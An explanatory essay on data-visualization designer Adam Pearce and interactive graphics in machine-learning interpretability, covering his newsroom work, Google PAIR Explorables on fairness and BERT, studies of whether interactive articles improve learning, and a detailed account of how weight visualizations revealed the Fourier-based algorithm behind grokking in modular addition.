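# Adam Pearce on interactive visualization in interpretability research

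## Who is Adam Pearce, and what tradition does he work in?

Adam Pearce is a data visualization specialist who makes interactive graphics about machine learning. He worked on the graphics desk of the New York Times until late 2018, then in People + AI Research (PAIR), a group at Google. By May 2024 he had moved to Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. There he was a core contributor to two March 2025 papers on the steps a language model takes to reach an answer.

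Readers have to piece together Pearce's view of visualization from brief remarks and the design of what he built, because he has not set out a general theory, as far as the public record shows. In *2018 Chart Diary*, he faulted newspaper graphics desks for giving readers too little chance to explore the models behind a graphic. In *Go hands-on with interactive AI visualizations*, Pearce (2020) wrote that people who have not studied AI still need to ask critical questions about it, that dense papers full of formulas serve them badly, and that interactive explanations can help. On neural networks, he wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that he wants a model to discover useful structures and people to then try to understand them.

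### Neural networks and interpretability

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an automatic procedure runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can label photographs or continue a sentence. Its makers still have no description of how it works, because the weights, unlike ordinary code, have no comments explaining them.

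Interpretability is research into why a trained model produces the outputs it does. In mechanistic interpretability, a more ambitious branch, researchers try to recover the algorithm a model runs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), one of the two papers Pearce contributed to, describes the aim as putting a model's internal transformations into language that people can understand. Anthropic presents its interpretability work as a way to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning in its models.

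Researchers can visualize a network's weights or its activations. The weights stay fixed after training and apply to every input, so a picture of them shows something about all cases. Activations are the values the network computes between input and output. Because they change with each input, a picture of them shows one case.

The smallest computing unit in a network is a neuron. Ameisen and colleagues explain that a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, perhaps because a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Recent work therefore breaks a network's activity down into features, units that people can often match to a single concept.

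### From the newsroom to Anthropic

By 2017 Pearce was making graphics for the New York Times. *10 Best Data Visualization Projects of 2017*, a list by the data graphics website FlowingData, included a histogram of summer temperatures that he made with Nadja Popovich. FlowingData considered histograms hard to present to a wide audience, but thought the pair had managed it by combining animation with annotation. It also pointed readers to Pearce's annual notes on the thinking behind his charts.

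The notes for 2018 cover election forecasts, flood maps, the New York subway and his departure from the Times. In an entry on the close races after the November midterm elections, he wrote that he had known it would be his last piece of breaking news. In the final entry, he wrote that people are less willing to answer questions when the caller cannot claim to be from the Times.

At Google he signed the 2020 post as PAIR's data visualization engineer. The post introduced AI Explorables, a series of articles with interactive graphics; the first two were about fairness. He kept using D3, a programming library for drawing data in a web browser, which he had used at the Times. On LessWrong, he said he had made a later Explorable, about the training of small networks, with "Lots of custom d3".

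The earliest dated evidence of Pearce at Anthropic is the author list of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a paper on extracting features from a Claude model, published on 21 May 2024. *Circuit Tracing* and its companion, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), followed in March 2025. Together they introduced and applied attribution graphs, which show how features influenced each other and the output on one prompt. Pearce also co-wrote "Tracing attention computation through feature interactions" with Harish Kamath, Chris Olah and others. It is cited in *CLT-Forge* (2026), a paper on a software library for making attribution graphs.

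Some of these documents are better evidence of what Pearce thinks than others. He wrote the diary alone and is frank in it about failures, but its subject is news graphics. The Google post carries only his name, but he wrote much of it as "we", on behalf of a group launching a product. His forum comments are a sentence or two each. *Circuit Tracing* has 27 authors, eight of them core contributors, so he put his name to its claims about what an interface is good for but may not have originated them. The design of a graphic is weaker evidence still, since a designer can have many reasons for adding a slider.

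### The ladder of abstraction

Describing a graphic on stock trading, Pearce wrote in the diary that he "took a step and a half up the ladder of abstraction". The phrase connects him to a wider way of thinking about interactive media. The designer Bret Victor uses "ladder of abstraction" for a method of understanding a system by moving between single cases and the whole space of cases.

Victor's example is a simulated car that steers by a simple rule, turning back at a fixed rate whenever it leaves the road. At ground level, the viewer watches the car drive. One step up, a line shows the car's entire path, so the viewer no longer needs a slider to move through time. At the next step, the paths for many turning rates are overlaid, revealing patterns that no single run would show. Higher still, each point on a chart represents one combination of turning rate and bend in the road, and its colour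 shows how long the car took to finish.

Each step up loses some detail. The chart at the top looks nothing like a car, and it can show that a certain turning rate does badly but not why. Victor therefore lets the viewer point at any spot on the chart and see the drive that produced it. He thinks the best insights come from going up to notice a pattern and back down to explain it, which requires an interactive graphic.

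Victor had in mind systems whose rules a person has written, and he set machine learning aside as a case where people might never see the rules. Interpretability researchers work on that case. Part of his method still applies, since a researcher can move between one input and many. But Victor's car had two or three quantities to vary, each with an obvious meaning, while a neural network has a vast number of unlabeled weights. Researchers must therefore find units worth studying before they can move up the ladder of abstraction.

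### Distill and the argument for rich interfaces

Machine learning researchers took up that problem most directly in the online journal Distill, which published peer-reviewed articles as web pages with interactive diagrams, often with the code behind them. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, two of its founding editors, made the general case for such work in their 2017 essay "Research Debt". They argued that a field builds up debt when its members publish results without explaining them clearly. A bad explanation saves its author effort once but makes more work for every reader, so the total extra work grows with the audience. Olah and Carter wanted the research community to treat clear explanation as a contribution in its own right, with its own skills and rewards.

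A year later, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) argued more specifically in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* that machine learning researchers had invented powerful methods for inspecting networks but studied each in isolation, with little thought to how people would use them. They said specialists in human-computer interaction had built rich interfaces but had not engaged deeply with these methods. They proposed treating the methods as parts that could be combined, and demonstrated this on GoogLeNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 classes.

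Olah and colleagues began with the activations. At each layer, GoogLeNet applies the same set of detectors at every position in the image, so the activations form a cube of numbers, with two dimensions for position and a third for the detector. The researchers paired each neuron with a synthetic image generated to excite it strongly, and called the result a semantic dictionary. A neuron could then be identified by a picture of, say, a floppy ear instead of an index number.

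A picture can show details that a label such as "floppy ear" leaves out. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in the droop and length of the ear and in what surrounds it. Other detectors may respond to things that have no common name. The authors' example is the column of shimmering light that the sun makes on rippling water.

Next they added attribution, the attempt to say how much each part of a network contributed to an output. They used a simple estimate. If a neuron has activation *a* and the score for a class is *y*, its attribution is

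*a* × ∂*y*/∂*a*,

the activation multiplied by the rate at which the score rises as the activation rises. A neuron with an activation of 2, where each extra unit adds 0.5 to the score for "Labrador retriever", gets an attribution of 1.

Researchers usually displayed attribution as a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that most affected the output. Olah and colleagues objected that a single pixel means little and that such a map covers only one class at a time and doesn't let readers explore further. Their combined interface shows whether a floppy ear at a certain place mattered, rather than a single pixel. A reader who hovers over a detector sees where in the image it was active and which classes it supported. Clicking on it shows the detectors in earlier layers that fed it and those in later layers that it fed.

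This produced more than a reader could take in, since one layer can hold tens of thousands of active neurons and even a few hundred detectors are overwhelming. Olah and colleagues used matrix factorization, which here sorts neurons into a handful of groups that tend to be active together. Any grouping loses information, and groups computed for one image do not suit the next. The designer therefore has to decide what to preserve, which Olah and colleagues treated as a decision about the interface as much as about the mathematics.

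They were open about how far to trust the results. Some neurons responded to mixtures such as cats and cars, and other researchers had found many attribution methods unreliable. An interface could also display nothing false and still lead people to wrong conclusions about the model. The demonstration was limited too, because they chose GoogLeNet partly for neurons that seemed unusually meaningful and did not test whether people who used the interfaces understood the network better than people who did not. The article makes a good case that combined methods let a researcher ask better questions, but it gives much less evidence on whether the answers are right.

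### After Distill

Distill's volunteer editors put the journal on hiatus in July 2021. They cited burnout, and they had also come to doubt that interactive articles needed a journal, since authors could publish on their own sites.

Anthropic's interpretability team does this in a series of web articles called the Transformer Circuits Thread. The 2024 and 2025 papers that Pearce co-wrote appeared there. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was pleased that the two from 2025 were web pages with interactive diagrams rather than PDFs. The series was still running in mid-2026, and it also carries rougher work. In the June instalment of *Circuits Updates* (2026), the team asked readers to treat its results like preliminary findings that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The interactive format has therefore outlasted the journal, but the series lacks the journal's editors and referees. The team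 did send an early version of *Circuit Tracing* to many readers for comment, which was a useful check, but one that the team itself controlled.

Several people link Distill to Pearce's work. Olah and Carter co-wrote *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and, with Pearce, the 2024 and 2025 Anthropic papers. Martin Wattenberg, a visualization researcher, gave comments on the 2018 article and later wrote PAIR's Explorable on grokking with Pearce and others. Grokking is a model's sudden shift to answering unseen cases correctly, long after it has fitted its training data. Wattenberg was also an early reader of *Circuit Tracing*. By 2025 he was at Harvard and a co-author of *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field that Ameisen and colleagues recommend to newcomers.

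Pearce works in the same form as Distill and has colleagues in common with it. This does not prove that he shares its editors' reasons, and he does not mention the journal in the 2018 diary, the Google post or his LessWrong comments. What he and Distill have in common may instead come from the New York Times newsroom, where Carter, like Pearce, had been a graphics editor. On the podcast Data Stories, Carter and his colleague Mike Bostock, the creator of d3, described a job that consisted mainly of making interactive graphics for the paper's website.

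## Why does he let readers manipulate the explanation?

Pearce gave his clearest reasons in the 2018 diary, in an entry about the stock market. After share prices dipped that February, he saw people commenting that stocks were on sale and it was time to buy. He wondered whether buying after a dip was better than selling. A trading simulator in the Wall Street Journal nearly answered his question, but to see the effect of a different trading threshold, readers had to type into a text field and wait for an animation to play.

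In his own version, Pearce turned off the animation and showed every threshold at once in a series of heatmaps, which use colour to represent numbers. Readers could compare trading rules by looking across a chart, without having to remember how the last run turned out. This was his step and a half up Victor's ladder of abstraction. He wrote that animations are good for introducing a concept but "start to get frustrating when they block interaction".

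He also wanted to let readers examine a model without downloading an IPython Notebook, a file that combines code with its results. A published notebook lets programmers check a newspaper's model, but it is little use to anyone else.

### The costs of interaction

In the same entry, Pearce conceded that people click on buttons less than designers like to imagine, and that mobile phones are a huge constraint on design. The heatmaps partly address the first problem, because readers can see the results for all the thresholds without clicking anything. Pearce doesn't make that connection himself, but he made a similar choice in a chart about the basketball player LeBron James.

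Pearce considered showing the basketball players' statistics in small cards that popped up on hover. A colleague suggested laying the cards out on the page instead, so readers could see the details without interacting. Pearce then tried making only the players' names appear on hover, but found the chart "super frustrating to use" because reading it took so much mousing. He shrank the circles and printed every name. He never states a rule for when to use interaction, but the two pieces suggest that he prints what readers need if it fits on the page and adds controls if it doesn't. Readers needed all the names to make sense of the basketball chart, and the names fitted. The stock model had more settings than a page could hold, so he gave readers a slider for the dates.

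That slider also took a lot of work. Pearce finished a rough draft of the stock piece in an evening, but polishing it took longer. Dragging the slider was slow, so he made the program store results for reuse, and the code ended up ugly. He didn't make a mobile version of a tournament chart on his own blog, and went for a bike ride instead.

He also did not think interaction was always the best way to explain something. He admired video because it can walk people through a complex chart in a friendlier way than scrolling. Earlier that year, he had helped make a piece about race and income that animated 10,000 dots to show what he counted as ten data points. When a reader complained about how long it took to watch, Pearce made a static version, which he thought was denser in information but had less impact.

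Years later, on LessWrong, Pearce gave someone else what he called an incredibly minor tip about a slider, which was to change "onchange" to "oninput" and drop the animation. In a web browser, "onchange" typically updates a graphic when the reader lets go of the slider, while "oninput" updates it continuously as the slider moves, so the reader can sweep through a range of values and see where something changes. He had made the same objection to the trading simulator, that waiting gets in the way of exploring.

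### Making fairness something to try

In his 2020 Google post, Pearce turned from newspaper models to AI systems, including ones that help decide who gets a loan. He wrote that Explorables would help people who can't follow the research papers question such systems, and would also "expand the conversation around machine learning and make it more inclusive". He aimed them at non-experts but hoped experts would find them thought-provoking too. The post gives no evidence that interactive graphics serve these aims better than clear prose.

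Pearce's *Measuring Fairness* (Google PAIR, May 2020) is about an invented medical test. About half of the people shown have a disease, and readers use a slider to set how aggressively the test diagnoses it. They follow two measures: the share of sick people who test positive, and the share of people testing positive who are sick. A more aggressive test misses fewer sick people but flags more healthy ones. That trade-off may be acceptable if there is a simple follow-up test, but less so if the treatment is in short supply.

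Pearce then divides the people into children and adults, with the disease more common among children. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 children and 40 of 100 adults are sick. In both groups the test catches 90% of sick people and wrongly flags 20% of healthy ones. It flags 54 sick children and 8 healthy ones, so 87% of the children's positive results are correct. Among adults it flags 36 sick people and 12 healthy ones, so only 75% are correct. If *p* is the share of a group that is sick, *r* the share of sick people the test catches and *f* the share of healthy people it wrongly flags, the share of positive results that are correct is

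*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This rises with *p* even when *r* and *f* stay the same.

Readers can try to close the gap by making the test less aggressive for adults. If it then flags 28 sick adults and 4 healthy ones, a positive result is about as reliable for adults as for children. But the test finds only 70% of sick adults, down from 90%. Pearce tells readers that no slider position makes both measures fair at once, and they can look for a counterexample.

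Readers' failure to find a setting that aligns the two measures doesn't prove that none exists. In a footnote, Pearce explains that the result depends on an assumption behind the sliders, that the model ranks people by how likely they are to be sick. Someone with complete control over both kinds of error in both groups could align the two measures. Perfect fairness becomes impossible only with a third measure, the share of healthy people who test negative. This follows from the formula, because if *r* and *f* are the same for both groups, the share of positive results that are correct can match only if *p* also matches or the test never flags a healthy person. Pearce includes another interactive model so that readers can check this. But readers who skip the footnote will think the first result is more general than it is, because the sliders offer only the possibilities that Pearce built in.

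He also warns that these mathematical standards leave out part of what people ordinarily mean by fairness.

In Google PAIR's *Hidden Bias*, which Pearce also signed in May 2020, the reader plays a college admissions officer who predicts students' grades from simulated data. The first method assumes that students will do as well as they did in high school, which is usually too optimistic. A model that learns from past students corrects for this, but it also learns from past discrimination. If a sexist college culture once lowered women's grades, the model still predicts lower grades for women after the culture has improved. Hiding gender may not help, because the model can combine other details into a substitute for it.

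Pearce ends with a case in which more information makes the model fairer. An alumni interviewer is biased against students from poorer households, although income has no effect on grades at this invented college. If the model is given each student's household income, it can correct for the interviewer's bias.

In the text of *Hidden Bias*, Pearce never asks readers to adjust anything. He changes one assumption at a time, and readers follow what happens to the predictions. In his Google post, he invites readers to try tuning the medical test but describes the grade model as a system that "we examine". *Hidden Bias* is therefore closer to the guided walk-through that he admired in video.

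### Letting readers question a language model

The fairness articles use invented cases whose workings Pearce already knew. *What Have Language Models Learned?*, published by Google PAIR in July 2021 under his name alone, lets readers experiment with a real model, BERT. BERT, one of the first large language models, learned by guessing hidden words in sentences from books and Wikipedia. Readers can click on a word to see what BERT would put in its place, or type their own sentence.

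For each blank, BERT assigns a probability to each of more than 30,000 words, word fragments and punctuation marks. Pearce changes one part of a sentence to see which probabilities shift. In his example about what people buy, cattle and horses are among the top predictions for one state, while clothes, books and art are among the most likely words for New York. One list would be hard to interpret because some words are likely in any sentence about shopping, but comparing two lists shows how the state's name affects the predictions.

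The method also works for groups of people. BERT predicts that someone called Elsie is older than someone called Lauren, and gives Jim more typically masculine jobs than Jane. Pearce notes that Elsies really are more likely to be older, but he worries about what happens when a company uses BERT to build hiring software that treats doctors as men. Because readers can write their own sentences, they can look for associations he didn't think to include, which the sliders in *Measuring Fairness* don't allow.

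Pearce gives several warnings about this kind of probing. When BERT fills in a year of birth, 1800, 1900 and 2000 are among its top predictions, because round numbers are common in its training text. In an appendix, he charts how BERT's predictions about men's and women's jobs change when sentences begin with different years, from 1908 to 2018. The gap between "he" and "she" shrinks by about the same amount for every job, but real change was much less even. Some occupations, such as accounting, went from mostly male to mostly female. Pearce can't tell whether the mismatch comes from the training data, the size of the model or the coarseness of the method.

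A single test can also make a model look less biased than it is. Pearce compares BERT with Zari, a version whose makers added copies of training sentences with the gendered nouns swapped. Zari gives nurses and doctors an equal probability of being "she". But its makers didn't swap names, and a test of pronouns alone would miss that Zari still associates masculine names with doctors almost as strongly as BERT does.

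Comparing the two models on the page is awkward because readers must track individual words as the chart changes. Google PAIR therefore points readers to BERT Difference Plots, an online code notebook with ideas for comparing the models systematically. In 2018 Pearce had wanted to spare newspaper readers the notebook, but here he recommends one for a comparison that the graphic doesn't handle well.

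### Do readers learn more?

*ViviDoc* (2026) describes a system that uses AI agents to help people produce interactive documents, with the aim of reducing the kind of labour Pearce complained about. The paper cites earlier studies as confirmation that such documents improve comprehension compared with static ones, but the evidence on Pearce's own articles is less favourable.

In *Thinking Like a Scientist*, Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025) tested four PAIR Explorables, including *Measuring Fairness* and *What Have Language Models Learned?*. They analysed results from 605 adults in the United States. Some used an interactive article, some read the same explanation as a static PDF, and some got no tutorial. Before and after, participants answered multiple-choice questions about realistic cases, such as software that screens job applicants. They had to identify the problem and choose suitable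 remedies.

On fairness, people who used the interactive article got better at choosing remedies, with average scores rising from 0.61 to 0.78 out of 1, while PDF readers' scores rose from 0.61 to 0.65. On another topic, the assumptions built into datasets, PDF readers improved more at identifying the problem, from 0.37 to 0.70, compared with 0.46 to 0.65 for the interactive group. Zhao and colleagues also compared the groups across all four topics, adjusting for their starting scores. PDF readers scored 0.01 lower than the interactive group, and people with no tutorial scored 0.04 lower, but neither difference was statistically significant.

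Zhao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the interactive articles are effective, mainly because their readers' scores rose. That is weak evidence, since scores on some topics also rose among people who had read nothing, perhaps because they had seen similar questions before. The researchers also looked at whether learning carried over to topics participants hadn't studied. The interactive group did significantly better there than people with no tutorial, but not significantly better than PDF readers.

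The results for *What Have Language Models Learned?* were worse, with scores declining in all three groups. Yet people who used the interactive article rated their own AI literacy at 3.77 out of 5 afterwards, up from 3.56, and PDF readers also became more confident. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are harder to grasp because they work with probabilities. The test also had only a few questions on each topic, so it may have missed things that readers learned about BERT.

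In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024) got a better result with a tool that runs GPT-2, an early language model, in the reader's browser. Users type in text, follow it through the model and change settings that affect how the model picks the next word. Cho and colleagues randomly assigned people who knew little about generative AI to the tool, a popular blog post or a video series. Ninety completed the study, which ended with a closed-book, seven-question quiz. The tool's users averaged 73.3%, significantly more than either of the other groups. The video group rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did, but scored as low as the blog readers.

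The quiz is good evidence that this tool taught beginners more than the blog post or the videos did. How much of that was due to interaction is less clear, because the three were separate works with different explanations and graphics. The tool also had a step-by-step guide, which users rated as its most helpful feature. Cho and colleagues had added it after some people in an earlier trial said they didn't know what to look at first. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the PDF was a closer match for the interactive version, and the advantage almost disappeared.

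Quick responses may help, as Pearce's advice about sliders would suggest. In an experiment described in *Explorable Proofs* (2026), some readers of mathematical proofs could call up worked examples of individual steps, while a comparison group could ask a chatbot. The readers with examples gave more correct and detailed answers. They opened 10.8 examples on average, while the comparison group made 2.8 queries. *Explorable Proofs* attributes at least part of the benefit to how fast and easy the interaction was, but notes that novelty may also have contributed. In Zhao and colleagues' study, however, the amount of interaction mostly had little or no relation to how much people improved.

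In *NeuroViz*, Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) measured what people thought of interactive tools but did not test what they had learned. NeuroViz animates the training of a small network. Green pulses carry activations forward, red pulses carry the error back, and each weight changes when the error signal arrives. The researchers asked 31 graduate students who had already studied neural networks to compare it with six other tools after using each for five to seven minutes.

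The students gave NeuroViz the highest average usability score, 80.97 out of 100. TensorFlow Playground, an older tool for experimenting with small networks, scored 77.82, but the difference was not statistically significant. NeuroViz also had the best averages for mental workload and trust. When students ranked five of the tools for clarity, TensorFlow Playground placed slightly ahead of NeuroViz, with a mean rank of 2.33 to 2.47. Of the 26 students who gave a clear answer, 19 said the tools had changed how transparent neural networks seemed to them.

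These ratings don't show that the students understood training any better. Sharma and Rawassizadeh's students gave one of the other tools, Transformer Explainer, only 66.85 for usability, though it had good results in Cho and colleagues' quiz. The two studies involved different people and very different amounts of time, but evidently a tool can teach beginners well and still get a low rating after a few minutes.

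## How can a picture of a network's weights lead to a hypothesis?

Pearce made one chart in his 2018 diary for his colleagues rather than for readers. The Times was publishing live results from telephone polls, but the call centres could send their records only every 15 minutes. The graphics code assumed that calls would arrive in the order they began. They didn't, which caused hard-to-trace bugs. Pearce suspected a fault in the team's data processing. He then plotted the call centre's timestamps against the upload times and found a bottleneck when call volumes were high. The team worked around it by spreading each new batch of calls at random over the next 15 minutes.

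Pearce wrote the model shown in the trading heatmaps, but the polling chart led him to a cause he had not suspected. A chart of a neural network's weights can also reveal an unexpected pattern, but the pattern is harder to explain because nobody designed the process behind it.

### A pattern that appears as the network improves

In *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) go through that work on a network small enough to draw in full. The network learns modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. It adds two numbers from 0 to 66 and gives the remainder after division by 67, so 40 + 30 makes 3.

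The researchers randomly divided all the pairs of numbers into a training set and a test set. At first the network only memorizes the training pairs and does no better than chance on the test pairs. Much later, its test accuracy rises steeply. Researchers first noticed this effect, called grokking, in 2021 in tiny models trained on toy tasks.

The network has 24 neurons, and each number has its own column of 24 input weights. To add two numbers, the network sums their columns and replaces any negative result with zero (ReLU). It then compares the resulting 24 values with 67 output columns, one for each possible answer, and picks the closest match. The network has 3,216 weights in total, few enough to show in a single heatmap.

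As readers move the pointer along a chart of the training run, the heatmap shows the weights at that moment. Early in training, the weights look like noise. Bands appear as test accuracy rises, and by the end each neuron's weights rise and fall several times as the input goes from 0 to 66. Pearce and his co-authors then sort the neurons by their number of cycles and draw each one as a line, so the bands appear as waves.

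The waves suggest that the network has learned some mathematical structure, and their timing suggests that the structure helps with unseen sums. Modular sums wrap around, so a circle is a natural guess. None of this explains what the network computes or why it stopped using a solution that already worked on the training data.

The researchers already had expectations when they looked at the picture. Pearce and Ghandeharioun (2023) announced the article on LessWrong in *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability*, where they credited the researcher Neel Nanda with the Fourier analysis they followed. They described their own additions as the visualizations of training and an explanation of how such a simple network solves the task. The article therefore demonstrates well how someone can get from a picture to a hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence that researchers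 got the idea from the picture.

### Why the network stops memorizing

To find out why the network changes its solution, Pearce and colleagues switched to a task whose correct solution they already knew. A network receives 30 random binary digits and must predict whether the first three contain an odd number of 1s. A network that has learned this rule should not use the other 27 digits, but one that has memorized its 1,200 training sequences will.

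The heatmap for this task shows large weights on digits all along the sequence while the network is memorizing. Later the weights on the 27 distracting digits fade almost to zero, and test accuracy becomes perfect.

Pearce and his co-authors attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Training in this task minimizes both the error on the training sequences and the sum of the weights' absolute values. Once the error is low, shrinking the weights can reduce the combined total even if the network's answers become slightly less confident. Consistent with this, the training error rises a little just before the network generalizes.

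The pictures also help explain the sudden jump in performance. Most weights move smoothly from the memorizing solution to the general one, and performance jumps when weight decay removes the last connections to the distracting digits.

In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) measured similar hidden progress in modular addition, using a specialized training rule and a modulus of 31. They followed 20 networks through a period in which the training error varied by less than 8%, which on its own would have suggested that the networks had stopped learning. During that period, test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%, and the share of variation in the neurons' activity that depended only on the sum of the two inputs grew from about 2% to 12%.

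A single training run could still give the impression that weight decay always leads to grokking. Pearce and his co-authors therefore trained over a thousand networks on the digit task, nine for each combination of settings because training is noisy. With too little weight decay, the networks never stopped memorizing. With more, they memorized first and generalized later. With still more, training and test error fell together, and with too much, the networks learned nothing. The LessWrong post's writer says they had not internalized this dependence on the settings before training lots of models.

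Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, have since developed a theory for such a map and tested it on modular addition, using an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates (the size of each training step) and weight decay strengths. In their theory, weight decay keeps the training error from reaching zero, and the remaining error continues to change what the network has learned. Where decay is weak, the wait before generalization is inversely proportional to the learning rate multiplied by the weight decay, so halving the decay roughly doubles the wait. The grid showed this relationship, as well as the regions where strong decay stops the network from generalizing or even from fitting its training data. Pracher and colleagues caution that simpler models, which learn no new features, can show the same timing, so the length of the delay can't establish what is happening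 inside a network.

### Finding the star

To study what the network computes, Pearce and colleagues built a smaller one. Before training it, they placed the numbers 0 to 66 evenly around a circle, giving number *i* the coordinates cos(2π*i*/67) and sin(2π*i*/67). They then trained only the 20 weights leading from these two coordinates into five neurons and from the neurons out to two coordinates. The network got every sum right.

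Each neuron now has two incoming and two outgoing weights, so each pair can be plotted as a point on a plane. The incoming points are spread almost evenly around a circle, about 72 degrees apart. The outgoing points are about 144 degrees apart from one neuron to the next, twice the incoming angle, so joining them in order makes a five-pointed star.

The doubling is useful because adding two points on a circle gives a direction midway between them. For 0 + 1, that direction is at position 0.5. For 34 + 34, which also makes 1, the direction is at position 34, on the opposite side of the circle. Doubling 0.5 gives 1, and doubling 34 gives 68, which also wraps around to 1.

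The researchers then returned to the network with 3,216 weights, which had no circle built in. They applied a discrete Fourier transform, which breaks each neuron's 67 weights into waves with 1 to 33 cycles. Most of the neurons' pattern came from waves with 4, 5, 7 or 26 cycles. When the researchers grouped the neurons by these cycle counts and plotted each group as they had plotted the five-neuron network, the same kind of star appeared.

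The small network had given them a specific pattern to look for. If the larger network worked differently, there would be no reason to expect its outgoing weights to turn at twice the rate of its incoming weights. Its training history also fits the explanation, since the test error improved after a short plateau at around 45,000 steps, as the group with seven cycles suddenly formed a star. Other training runs settled on other frequencies, so those four aren't special.

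### What the mathematics proves

The star shows a regularity in the weights, and Pearce and his co-authors proved why it would produce correct sums in an idealized network. They replaced ReLU with squaring, following earlier work on modular addition. Let *ω* = 2π/67, the angle between neighbouring numbers, and suppose there are *N* neurons, evenly spaced at angles *iθ*, where *θ* = 2π/*N*. Neuron *i* then adds the following amount to the score for a candidate answer *c*:

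[cos(*aω* − *iθ*) + cos(*bω* − *iθ*)]² · cos(*cω* − 2*iθ*).

Standard trigonometric identities split this into three waves. Two of them have angles that differ from neuron to neuron, and over five evenly spaced neurons they cancel out. In the third, the doubled angle in the outgoing weight exactly removes the neuron's own angle, so all the neurons reinforce one another. What remains is

score(*c*) ∝ cos²((*a* − *b*)*ω*/2) · cos((*a* + *b* − *c*)*ω*).

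The first factor is the same for every candidate answer, so it can't change which one wins. It is never zero, because 67 is odd. The second factor is largest when *c* is the correct remainder. For 40 + 30, it is 1 at *c* = 3 and about 0.996 at *c* = 4.

That margin is enough to rank the answers, but neighbouring answers still score almost the same. Larger weights would widen the gap but increase the weight decay penalty. Using several frequencies widens it with a smaller penalty. In a group with seven cycles, neighbouring answers are seven times as far apart on the circle. If frequencies 4, 5, 7 and 26 count equally, and ignoring the first factor, the correct answer scores 4. Its neighbour scores 0.93 + 0.89 + 0.79 − 0.76, or about 1.85. The highest-scoring wrong answer is 18 places away and scores about 2.07, so the waves line up closely only at the correct answer.

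McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) showed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that a network needs only a few frequencies to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. The number needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so a much larger modulus needs only a few more.

The first factor matters more once a network combines frequencies, because it weights each frequency differently for each pair of inputs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that this factor leaves smaller false peaks at 2*a* and 2*b*, even when every frequency is present. For 40 + 30, these would be at 13 and 60, each about half as high as the correct peak at 3.

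### Testing the match

The evidence in the 2023 article consists of bands and stars that anyone can see in the charts, frequencies calculated from the weights, and a proof of the formula. The proof applies to squaring, but the trained network uses ReLU, for which the construction is slightly inexact. Pearce and Ghandeharioun thought it was close enough for the network to make up the difference by combining frequencies. They supported the match between the construction and the trained network by comparing shapes and plotting the wave that each group of neurons adds to the output. They did not report how deleting a group affects the answers.

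Later experiments have made the match more convincing. He and colleagues trained a 512-neuron ReLU network on addition modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with squaring without retraining. The network still got every answer right. When they instead had each neuron pass on its input unchanged, accuracy fell to about 4%. The reason is that ReLU(*x*) equals half of *x* plus half of |*x*|. The contributions from *x* cancel across the neurons, leaving |*x*|, which, like *x*², treats positive and negative inputs alike.

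In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues had already explained how ReLU neurons can come so close to the exact answer. They studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained on addition modulo 59. In these networks too, each neuron's output angle was almost exactly double its input angle. Each neuron acts like one rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve, and the exact area gives the desired wave, cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *k* sets the frequency. The estimate has some error because the number of rectangles is limited. This explanation let Yip and colleagues use the network's weights to calculate limits on its error without running every possible sum.

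*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes a more direct test on networks trained to add modulo 31. The researchers kept or removed a network's leading frequencies and compared the effect with doing the same to randomly chosen frequencies. The networks depended on their leading frequencies, including one trained with a different learning rule, though its dependence was spread over more frequencies.

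### What the pictures left unsettled

A network's weights can show a periodic pattern even when the network does not generalize. Pearce and colleagues found a small network, trained without weight decay, that began to generalize and then went back to memorizing while keeping its periodic structure. They also found settings that made a network generalize, memorize and then generalize again. A neat circle is not always necessary either, since some networks that treat their two inputs differently solve the task with less circular representations. The final heatmap alone could therefore mislead a researcher, who would also need the test accuracy.

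The heatmap also leaves out part of how the researchers trained the main network. When they trained the input and output weights directly, the network did not generalize, even with weight decay. They had to build at least one of the two sets of weights as the product of two smaller tables, and the heatmap shows only the product. These combined weights are large, which doesn't fit the simple account that weight decay shrinks whatever the network doesn't need. The simplification shows up only after the Fourier transform, as fewer active frequencies. The article leaves open why splitting the input weights and splitting the output weights have different effects.

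McCracken and colleagues have since found a related effect. Networks with a single layer of neurons and no trainable table for encoding the inputs learn every available frequency, which would be 33 for a modulus of 67. Adding such a table, or more layers, cuts the number to a handful, but the researchers do not know why.

He and colleagues give a fuller account of how a neuron ends up with one frequency. At the start, its random weights contain a little of every frequency, and all of them grow. The one that comes to dominate is usually one that starts out strong and whose incoming and outgoing angles are already close to the doubled relationship. When some sums are held back for testing, the network first memorizes the training sums with a messy mixture of frequencies. Weight decay then removes the weaker ones, and test error drops. This agrees well with what Pearce and his co-authors saw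 in the digit task. But *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work had not fully explained why training on these sums favours such waves, since a network may be able to use them without training having to find them.

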